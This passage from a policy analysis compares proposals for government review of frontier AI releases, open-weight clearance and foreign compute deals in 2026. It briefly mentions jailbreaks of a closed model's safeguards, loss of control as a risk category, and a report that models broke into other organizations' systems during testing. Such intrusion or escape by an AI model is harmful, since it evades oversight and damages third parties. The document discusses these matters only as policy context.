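OpenAI and Anthropic published plans eight days apart in June 2026, and they disagree on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes requiring the most capable models, including its own, to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the expertise to do it. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to launch, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI maintains that representative government, not private companies acting alone, should decide how society manages these risks.

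In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviews the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Her central criticism is that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is just a government testing team with a disclosure rule. She argues that publicity and later lawsuits may be enough for most harms but cannot undo a catastrophe. She also objects to allowing a model's release when CAISI is late, because the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests adequate funding or a limited extension instead.

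Khan is equally wary of the sequence. Congress could cancel state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop tests for some of the risks. In between, developers might face neither state laws nor federal tests. OpenAI would gain from that gap and from keeping the decision to launch its models. But it accepted a mandatory evaluation and rejected blanket protection from liability for severe harms.

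Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. Khan describes it as a testing system in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. In an open letter the same month, Dario Amodei called for rules to block unsafe releases, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). Two days after the framework appeared, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. Because Anthropic had already proposed government testing, its complaints about that order are harder to dismiss as hostility to regulation. The company also has commercial reasons for its position. A published standard would protect it from another surprise order, and a demanding test would cost more for rivals that have spent less on safety work.

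Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS official judged the one-page document by the law on CFIUS mitigation agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. The former official argues that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies used "will" only for a commitment to meet regularly.

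### Investment committee, drug regulator or aviation regulator

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared a possible pre-release review to drug approval, according to Rasser. The choice of comparison matters because regulators handle uncertainty differently.

A drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective for a stated use. If the trials are inconclusive, the medicine stays off the market. The FAA publishes airworthiness standards, and a manufacturer must show that its design meets them. After certification, the manufacturer can build many aircraft to that design, but the FAA can still order repairs or ground the fleet. In a CFIUS case, the government has the burden of proof.

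| Template | Who has to prove what | Who decides | What an approval covers | Closest AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment committee (CFIUS) | The government must find a security risk | Several departments, then the President | One deal | Massey |
| Drug approval (FDA) | The company must show safety and effectiveness | One agency | One drug, for stated uses | Third Way |
| Aviation certification (FAA) | The manufacturer must show that a design meets published standards | One agency, which delegates some checks | Every aircraft built to the design | Anthropic |

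The proposals combine these features in different ways. Rasser would use a single agency like the FDA but put the burden of proof on the government, as CFIUS does. Under *Certified Safe* (2024), a developer would apply for certification, as an aircraft maker does, and the regulator would follow the model through five phases, from the first idea to the period after deployment. Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would need certification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If independent tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

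The two rules would treat a model differently if its safeguards held in testing but the testers suspected that a skilled attacker could get past them. The drug rule would keep the model off the market until the developer removed the doubt, while Rasser's rule would allow its sale unless the government could validate the suspicion. A strict version of the drug rule could stop almost every release, as Anthropic argued of the government's standard in June. Under Rasser's rule, officials may need months to prove a danger that already exists. A workable statute would probably require the developer to show that it had run specified tests and fixed the problems they revealed, and require the government to justify anything further.

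Aviation certification is the most attractive template for developers because a company can design a product to meet a known standard. AI does not have such standards yet, and Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for testing loss of control or even cyber and weapons capabilities. Until there are, officials would be judging models case by case, whatever the law called the process. Aviation also shows the risk of delegating certification. The FAA let Boeing employees do some of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and investigators criticized that arrangement after two fatal crashes. Auditors paid by AI labs would face a similar conflict of interest.

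*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) bases its proposal on nuclear safety. Agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. Government examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, where they could see dangerous behaviour while a model was still in development.

### A committee or a single agency?

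The best argument for a committee is that no agency has all the relevant knowledge. The Energy Department understands nuclear weapons, the NSA cyberattacks, and health agencies pathogens. Departments also have different biases. An intelligence agency may want to keep a model's hacking skills for its own use, while the Commerce Department may care more about exports. If they have to agree, each must defend its view to the others. Liu's complaint about the NSA Director acting alone supports sharing the decision in some form.

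A committee is also easier to start. CFIUS began with an executive order, whereas Rasser's agency and its emergency powers would need an act of Congress. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for people worried about AI risk, thinks a veto-proof majority for strong rules would be hard to assemble. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 elections, he counted at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. But a committee created by executive order would have no power to stop a domestic release, and the next President could abolish it.

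Critics of CFIUS give reasons for caution about copying it. Kilcrease (2023), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, recommended a stronger legal check on possible "mission creep" and new privacy laws so that the committee would not have to handle data risks only indirectly related to investment. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and America First Investment*, call CFIUS "ripe for reform" seven years after Congress expanded its reach. Heifetz, a lawyer who handles CFIUS matters, has an interest here. The committee has acknowledged some of the problem. According to Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026), in July 2026 the committee was adding an internal "shot clock" and consultations before filing to cut delay and make its work easier to follow.

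Mission creep would be a greater risk for an AI review committee than for CFIUS. CFIUS is limited to deals with foreign buyers, but ten departments looking for security concerns could turn almost any complaint about a general-purpose model into one. The committee would also need someone to run the tests, which is why Massey paired his with a new agency. A committee of cabinet members would not protect against the political grudges Rasser fears, because the President can fire all of them.

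For those reasons, the case for a single agency is stronger for testing and routine decisions. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, so one well-staffed body could examine every major model and would be accountable for delays and mistakes. Shared decisions make more sense for disputed cases. Export licensing already divides the work in roughly this way. A single agency would still depend on other departments' secrets, and Khan warns that the clearances and channels for sharing them with CAISI do not yet exist in usable form.

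### The case against any review before release

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, opposes any such review. He works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, and wrote in May, when the White House was considering an interagency review. He mainly argues that any checkpoint gives the government leverage over the companies that must pass it. He warns that officials might first ask for safeguards against cyberattacks, and a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

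Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended security assessments to public generative AI services in 2023. He writes that regulators came to withhold approval until a model also satisfied them on "core socialist values". He would keep voluntary testing by CAISI, with companies sharing significantly more capable models a few weeks before launch.

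Five weeks after Loesel wrote, the Commerce Department's export letter showed that officials could exert this kind of pressure without a review law, even on a company that had cooperated with voluntary testing. A statute could reduce the pressure by listing the dangers officials may consider, requiring written reasons and letting developers appeal in court. Loesel's argument still has force, because a mandatory review would apply to every major release, while the export letter was an exception. His argument is strongest against a broad test such as "national security" and much weaker against a list of specific weapons and cyber capabilities.

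Another objection concerns competition. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, says the licensing he saw there enriched incumbents and kept others out, and Massey cites him in rejecting licences for AI. However, Massey's committee could prohibit the release of a model's code, so a developer might notice little difference from licensing. High thresholds, such as those of Americans for Responsible Innovation, would spare most startups. Khan replies that the burden would then fall on a startup when it reached the frontier and began to threaten the largest labs.

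*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, another think tank, takes a middle position. They think rapid progress toward automating AI research justifies some preparation, but they want to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. They would start by giving the government and the public more information and building the government's capacity to understand it. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly favours public disclosure, a government body to receive sensitive information, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

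Some critics want stricter rules. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a process companies help to design cannot be independent of them. She compares AI unfavourably with medicines, which companies must test under FDA rules. A weak review might even make matters worse if customers took it as a government endorsement.

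Disclosure avoids most of these problems and is much less burdensome than a review with a veto. But it would not have settled the June 2026 dispute over how dangerous a known jailbreak was.

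## Should the release of open model weights need clearance?

The case for government review before release is strongest for open-weight models, because officials can do little once the weights are published. Such a review would also be hardest to administer for these models. CFIUS examines a buyer and binds the parties with an agreement, but a developer that publishes weights has no buyer and little control over the people who download them. Officials and lawmakers have considered the problem several times since 2024, but publishing weights still requires no federal clearance.

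### Why publication cannot be reversed

Developers cannot recall published weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that websites can delete their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can pass them on. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network designed so that no single party controls it.

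Anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model can share the altered copy. Users also get past the safeguards of closed models, but the developer can repair them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, anyone who wanted the exploits could have kept using the old version.

If officials wrongly hold back an open-weight model, they can allow its release a month later, but they cannot correct a wrong approval. This justifies a delay long enough to learn something about the model, but not an indefinite one. No test can rule out every danger, so the same reasoning would keep every model private forever.

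NTIA adds that people usually run the largest models in commercial data centres, so legal demands to remove such a model could still limit its ordinary use. Such demands would do much less against a foreign intelligence service with its own servers.

### What the agencies would have to review

Anyone can download published weights, so the agencies would have to judge a model by what its most dangerous plausible user could do with it. Some developers attach licences that forbid harmful uses, but NTIA notes that these can be hard to enforce, and a person planning a cyberattack has no reason to obey one.

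The agencies would also have to test the model with its safeguards removed. Larkfield, the imaginary company in the earlier example, satisfied its reviewers by retraining a classifier. This works because the classifier runs on Larkfield's servers, between the user and the model. For an open release, Larkfield would have to change the model itself, perhaps by retraining it without the chemistry data that made it dangerous, which could take months and might not work.

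Mitigation would therefore play a smaller part than in CFIUS cases. The government could ask for a delay, a weaker version or early warning for network defenders, but in many cases the agencies would have to choose between allowing and forbidding publication, a choice CFIUS usually avoids.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 study

President Biden ordered the NTIA study in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments. The study assessed "marginal risk", the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. By this measure, a model that only repeats what is in a textbook adds little risk, even if the subject is alarming.

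In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to keep the option of restricting some classes of them later. Meanwhile, it recommended that officials collect evidence, set thresholds for action and measure how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones.

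NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence of a danger might appear only after someone has built or released the dangerous model. Measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones partly addresses this. If a closed model shows a new ability to attack networks, officials have until open models catch up to patch systems and decide whether to restrict weights. But the warning is useful only if an agency is ready to act on it, and the study left the decision about restrictions for later.

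### The ENFORCE Act

Two months before NTIA published its study, four members of the House proposed a bill that could have required licences to export model weights. The *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, would have let the President require Americans to get a Commerce Department licence before exporting a "covered" AI system or engaging in other activities that might support the development or use of one.

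The interim definition included model weights and covered any system whose abilities posed a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, such as making it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks or escaping human control. A system would have counted if someone could foreseeably modify it to have those abilities, even if the developer had added safeguards. That is the right test for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards. The Commerce Department would have had 365 days to write a final definition in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments.

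Representative Michael McCaul, who introduced the bill, said it would let officials control closed systems without "affecting open-source models", according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. The text he introduced did not exempt open-source models. It extended the licensing power to items that existing export law does not control, which could include published software. Its last section would also have stopped the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials", from applying to exports controlled under the same part of the law as the new AI power.

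The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* defended the bill more carefully, arguing that it imposed no controls itself and only confirmed the Commerce Department's authority over weights. This is accurate, but a lab planning a release a year ahead has to consider what officials could do as well as what they have done. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill did not become law before that Congress ended.

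### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department used existing law to issue a rule on the "diffusion" of AI technology. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), models with widely available weights were "not subject to controls". The rule's security guidelines for data centres, copied in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also stated that they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

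Under the AI diffusion rule, an American lab would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to one company in India, with a presumption of refusal, but it could have posted the same weights online for everyone in India without asking. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* attributes this to the general principle that export regulations do not cover published technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives a different reason, that open models were smaller. If size was the reason, the case for exempting open weights would have weakened as open models grew.

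The rule also tied the control on closed models to the most advanced open model. If that open model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would have been free to export, even though it was well above the original threshold. This was sensible, since guarding a model achieves little if anyone can download a stronger one. But neither ArentFox Schiff nor WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes the comparison as limited to American models, so a Chinese lab could apparently have loosened American controls by publishing a large model.

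Closed models built on open ones caused more difficulty. If a company trained published weights further and kept the result private, the rule controlled the new model only when the extra training exceeded a threshold. WilmerHale put the threshold at 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff put it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations used for the most advanced open model. These two experienced law firms gave different figures for the same rule, and a university laboratory with no export lawyer would have had little chance of working out the right one.

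The Commerce Department did not believe any existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule, according to WilmerHale. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and told enforcement staff not to apply it. No developer had to apply for a licence for its weights, so the rule provides no evidence of how such reviews would have worked.

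### The exemption in 2026

Executive Order 14409 defined a covered model by its cyber capability, but the officials who wrote the framework appear to have also excluded open models. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed at the White House in August said that a covered model had to be closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

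Because nobody can recall open weights after release, irreversibility would suggest giving them priority for review, but the exemption gives officials an early look only at models that a developer can still patch or withdraw.

Leaving out Chinese models has a practical explanation. The framework depends on cooperation, and a Chinese lab has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese families of open models. But this does not explain why the framework also exempts open-weight models from American developers such as OpenAI, which already submits its closed models.

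Politics partly explains why the administration reviews closed models but not open ones. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that some officials in Washington had considered restricting open weights, and that companies across the technology industry objected. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" finishing its process. His complaint about speed applies equally to closed models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants mandatory reviews of both kinds. His company sells access to closed models and would benefit if the government slowed cheaper open ones, but his position also follows from the danger of releases that nobody can reverse.

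### What open research would lose

In 2024, NTIA listed Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI among the publishers of open models. Meta, Google and Microsoft could hire staff to handle a government review. The Allen Institute and EleutherAI are non-profit research groups, and an expense that would be minor for Microsoft might keep them from publishing.

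Other researchers depend on these releases. With the weights, they can adapt a model to a language that its developer neglected, or run it on hospital records without sending the records to another company. They can also repeat one another's experiments, which is difficult with a hosted model because the developer may change or retire it. In a letter opposing parts of the ENFORCE Act, the civil liberties organization ACLU (2024) and three allied groups emphasized audits for discrimination. An auditor who can only send queries to a model learns much less than one who can inspect it.

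The letter also credited open work with some of the main advances in AI, including the AlexNet image-recognition design and the PyTorch and TensorFlow programming tools. These examples support openness in general better than they support publishing frontier weights, because a clearance rule limited to the most capable models would not have covered any of them.

The ACLU identified a problem with the export exception for published software, which a developer can lose by restricting further sharing. Many supposedly open models come with conditions, such as limiting use to research or banning harmful uses. A developer that added such conditions out of caution might lose the exception, while one that released its model without conditions would keep it.

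Researchers may withhold work even when a rule does not apply to them. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a graduate student who is unsure whether a definition covers their work may not publish. Nobody has measured this effect for model weights, because the United States has never enforced a licensing rule for publishing them, and the closest precedent is encryption.

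### What happened with encryption code

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and the department replied that he needed a licence because the program counted as a munition. He sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him by two votes to one.

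The judges objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, that applications sent to the President had no firm deadline, and that applicants had no meaningful review in court. They did not hold that the government could never review code before publication. The panel relied on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a censor must decide within a short fixed time, a court must be able to rule promptly, and the government must bear the burden of proving that it may suppress the film.

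Bernstein's victory has limited value as a precedent because the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules so that people could post encryption source code online after notifying the government. A few months later, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to the trial court without striking the rules down.

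The controls on encryption also failed in practice. The government exempted printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. A frontier model has far too many weights to print. Encryption was also easier for foreigners to develop independently, since a skilled programmer could write a strong program without expensive hardware. Controls on weights might therefore remain effective for longer than those on encryption did.

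### How the free-speech objection applies to weights

Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects weights as it protects source code. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that it generally does not protect weights. The ACLU acknowledged this debate but pointed out that the ENFORCE Act covered whole AI systems, including any source code. Congress could avoid much of that objection by regulating only the weights and letting developers publish code, research papers and descriptions of their training methods.

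If courts did protect weights, the ACLU argued, the government would need evidence that the danger was more than speculative, and a rule that closely fitted the danger. The ENFORCE Act listed dangers only as examples, so officials could have added others. In May 2024 the ACLU wrote that it knew of no evidence beyond speculation that AI appreciably increased the risk of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That was a fair challenge then, but it is no longer convincing for cyberattacks, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing.

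A direct copy of CFIUS would be especially vulnerable under the reasoning in *Bernstein*. CFIUS applies a broad national security standard, and courts cannot review the President's decision. Those features are easier to defend when a foreign company wants to buy a business than when an American wants to publish something. Rasser's proposed agency, with court review and the burden of proof on the government, would be a much better model for open weights. Drafters could follow it as a precaution even if they agree with Rozenshtein about the First Amendment.

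### Narrower kinds of clearance

A high computing threshold would exempt most researchers from clearance. When the Commerce Department chose 10^26 training operations in January 2025, it expected to cover no existing model, and university projects use far less computing power. But a smaller model trained on the right biological data could be more useful to a weapon-maker than a huge general one. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024) reports that one school, worried about biological weapons, urged the government to decide which capabilities would justify controls and apply them only to the most concerning models. Officials could combine the two approaches by testing general models above a computing threshold, along with specialized biological models listed by name, and restricting only those that fail.

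Another option is a research exemption, under which a developer gives the weights to vetted researchers but not to the public. This would preserve many audits, but someone would have to do the vetting. The government has a poor record here, since it published no criteria for choosing which organizations could use Mythos 5 in 2026. Foreign scientists at American universities could face further limits under the deemed-export rules. Each extra copy of the weights also makes a leak more likely, so a developer could not share them as widely as in an ordinary open release.

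Staged release suits open weights better. The developer first offers hosted access, watches how people try to misuse the model, and publishes the weights later. According to NTIA, the purpose is to give risks at one stage time to appear before the developer widens access. Government reviewers could work during the hosted stage, when the developer already has customers and can still fix problems. Staged release costs more for non-profits without their own servers, but a high threshold would exempt most of them.

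Suppose a lab opens hosted access on 1 March and plans to publish the weights on 1 June. Reviewers would have three months of evidence from actual use while the public benefited from the model. If they found a serious danger in May, they could ask a court to stop the publication. If they found nothing by the deadline, the weights would be published on time. Default clearance is riskier here than for a hosted model because officials who finished their review late could not undo the release, so Congress could allow one short extension if a judge agreed that the tests needed more time.

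### If Chinese labs publish anyway

The hardest objection to answer is that requiring clearance for American models achieves nothing if Chinese developers publish comparable weights. American law can't make a lab in Beijing wait for approval, and attackers could use the Chinese models instead. The Straits Times described many Chinese open models that rival top American products, with Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, drawing the most attention.

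Chinese open models still trail the best closed American ones. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks, Kimi K3 scored 44 in September 2026 and the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46 for its newest open model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58. A reviewer would need to know whether an open model matches a closed one at finding software flaws or helping someone make a pathogen, and a combined score cannot show that.

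With that caution, the gap suggests that the objection holds for most releases but not for the most important ones. Blocking an American model no more capable than Kimi K3 would hurt its developer and make little difference to attackers. But if the model were as strong as Claude Opus 5.5, blocking release of its weights would withhold something attackers cannot yet download. Congress could write this distinction into law by automatically clearing any model that adds no dangerous ability beyond those already public. The diffusion rule used a crude version of this idea, comparing models by the number of operations used to train them.

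If Chinese open models reach a dangerous cyber capability only a few months after American closed ones, defenders can still use that time to find and patch flaws with the closed models. The same delay would help less against biological weapons, because vaccines and laboratory safeguards take much longer to develop than software patches. But a biological attack could do so much harm that even a shorter or less certain delay might be worthwhile.

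Chinese progress also depends partly on closed American models. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were making large-scale efforts to extract capabilities from these models, according to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper. The companies allegedly used false accounts to collect the models' answers for distillation. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. If these accusations are correct, policing accounts and chip sales would do more to slow Chinese open models than reviewing releases of American open weights. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, made a related point against the ENFORCE Act, noting that a national commission on AI had recommended export controls on chips and chip-making equipment but not on models.

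American companies already rely on Chinese weights. A House investigation reported in November 2026 that Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support and that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, had built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. Companies chose these models because they were good and cheap, and the investigators concluded that no American open model matched them in both quality and price. A slow or unpredictable clearance process for American weights would widen that gap. The investigators did not establish that any of the companies had a cyberattack or leak because of the Chinese models.

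The Republican chairmen of the two committees behind the investigation proposed a national effort to develop American open-weight models. They also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, and to let buyers see which models a product contains. Such rules could reduce American dependence on Chinese software, but they would not stop an attacker from downloading a dangerous Chinese model.

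## How would foreign compute deals be reviewed?

A Chinese lab that cannot buy advanced American chips may still be able to rent them from a data centre in another country. American companies are building and supplying very large data centres for foreign governments, and these deals affect who can train and run powerful models. Officials review the chips in such a deal, sometimes closely, but no agency reviews the whole deal, including the operator, the tenants, the owners and the models on the servers.

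### What could go wrong with a data centre abroad

Officials have worried longest about diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to someone who could not have bought them directly. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), they suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips.

Renting computing power achieves much the same result without moving any hardware. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was tightening its controls on China. Data centres in those countries sold computing time to Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention rented computing.

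Model weights are a separate problem because a developer that runs a model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi has to load the weights onto machines there, where an employee, a government or a thief might copy them. The site may also be in a war zone. In March 2026 strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much* (2026). In September Amazon said it could not restore data it had stored in only one of its zones there.

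The last issue is leverage, because a country whose AI industry runs on American chips needs American permission to keep expanding. Some officials see this as a benefit of exporting, since Washington could withhold permission in a later dispute. The dependence also gives allies a reason to look for another supplier.

### Chip licences

Exporters apply to BIS for chip licences, and the Defense, Energy and State departments can object, as they can for other controlled goods. The rules require a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to almost every destination. But after May 2025, BIS enforced this requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) repeated in guidance on 31 May that exports to such companies need a licence wherever the companies operate. An exporter could still ship chips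 to a Malaysian company's data centre without a licence.

When BIS requires a licence, it can set detailed conditions. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company selling chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 can send China and Macau no more than half as many as it ships to American users. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and each shipment must be tested before it leaves the United States. Officials can check compliance with most of these terms. But the terms apply to the sale of a product, so they don't settle who will own or run a data centre years later.

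### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to sell complete packages of American AI abroad. Under the order, the Commerce Secretary must consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office when choosing packages. Industry groups had submitted 78 applications by the first deadline, 30 June 2026. Officials had expected a third as many and warned that the Commerce and State departments were short of staff, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

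On 16 November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Each offers a full package of chips, data tools, models, security and applications. The department reviews the packages against national security, foreign policy and programme requirements. Members get priority when they apply for export licences, help with federal finance and support from American diplomats, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*.

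Selection does not grant a licence. It happens before the consortium has a particular buyer, so officials cannot judge the buyer yet. A second route, which the department scheduled to open on 30 November, is for consortia formed around a specific foreign deal. This is closer to a review of a whole compute deal. But companies apply because they want help, and a consortium that expects awkward questions can skip this route and apply for licences instead.

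The Commerce Department must also promote the packages it vets. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If a sale would happen without federal help, supporting it gains the government little, though officials could at least demand better security terms in return.

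### The OpenAI campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the launch of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that the campus would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. The project was based on a new framework between the two governments. G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, would lead a consortium with American partners, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres.

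OpenAI's part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that also involves Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in October that G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating that year. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would power roughly 100,000 advanced chips.

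The presidents celebrated the campus before any agency had published an assessment of it. The chips still needed licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, for G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

In July 2026 BIS largely replaced those licences with a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). G42 and its cloud company, Core42, can now receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, can do so with no end date. Other companies may ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and BIS weighs each applicant's compliance record. The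 Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role.

BIS named G42 and Core42 in the rule itself instead of putting them through this procedure. It classed the rule as "not significant", so it did not need the formal White House review, in which major regulations circulate among agencies. Officials may still have consulted one another privately. BIS explained the decision by citing the UAE's military ties with the United States, its help in the war against Iran and its work on export controls. Military help is weak evidence that a data centre company can keep out Chinese customers, though rewarding an ally is a legitimate aim of foreign policy.

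BIS's approval requires G42 and Core42 to apply under the 30-day procedure to keep their status if they have not "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a requirement and did not know how the companies could meet it. G42 might have to incorporate in an American state, sell a majority stake or put its most sensitive work under a separate American board. G42 replied that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

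These possibilities would affect security very differently. Incorporating in Delaware would change G42's paperwork but leave the same people in charge of the servers. A separate American board could control access to the servers even if Emirati investors kept most of the shares. Unless officials defined what becoming American meant, the requirement would probably fail CFIUS's test for its own conditions, because nobody could verify compliance.

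| Decision about the campus | Who reviewed it | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Political approval, May 2025 | The two governments | General commitments on protecting technology |
| Blackwell chips for G42, November 2025 | Commerce, through licensing | Security and reporting requirements |
| Licence-free chips for G42 and Core42, July 2026 | Commerce, by rule | Status ends in April 2027 unless the companies become American or BIS renews it |
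| Renting capacity to Chinese companies | No clear requirement until November 2026, then Commerce above a threshold | Commerce decides case by case |
| Loading a closed model's weights onto the servers | No dedicated review | None |

### What a single committee would have added

A CFIUS-style committee could have covered the whole campus in a single review. The consortium would have filed one notice covering the chips, operators, likely tenants and models. The Director of National Intelligence would have written a threat analysis, and the Defense and Energy departments would have had votes. The committee could have made Lutnick's statement that American companies would operate the data centres a binding term, with inspections and penalties. It could also have required the consortium to remove model weights from the site if the consortium's ownership changed or the fighting came closer.

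A binding agreement matters most after the chips arrive. Without one, if G42 did something that worried U.S. officials but broke no export rule, their main remedy would be to withhold future chips, while those already in Abu Dhabi would keep running.

The committee would probably not have blocked the campus, since its members answer to the President and Trump had attended the launch. A review would also have slowed the deal, since a full CFIUS case can take 105 days or more. It would likely have produced better conditions and a written record of each department's objections. American officials would still find it harder to enforce an agreement with a foreign company about a foreign building than one about a business in California.

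### Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42

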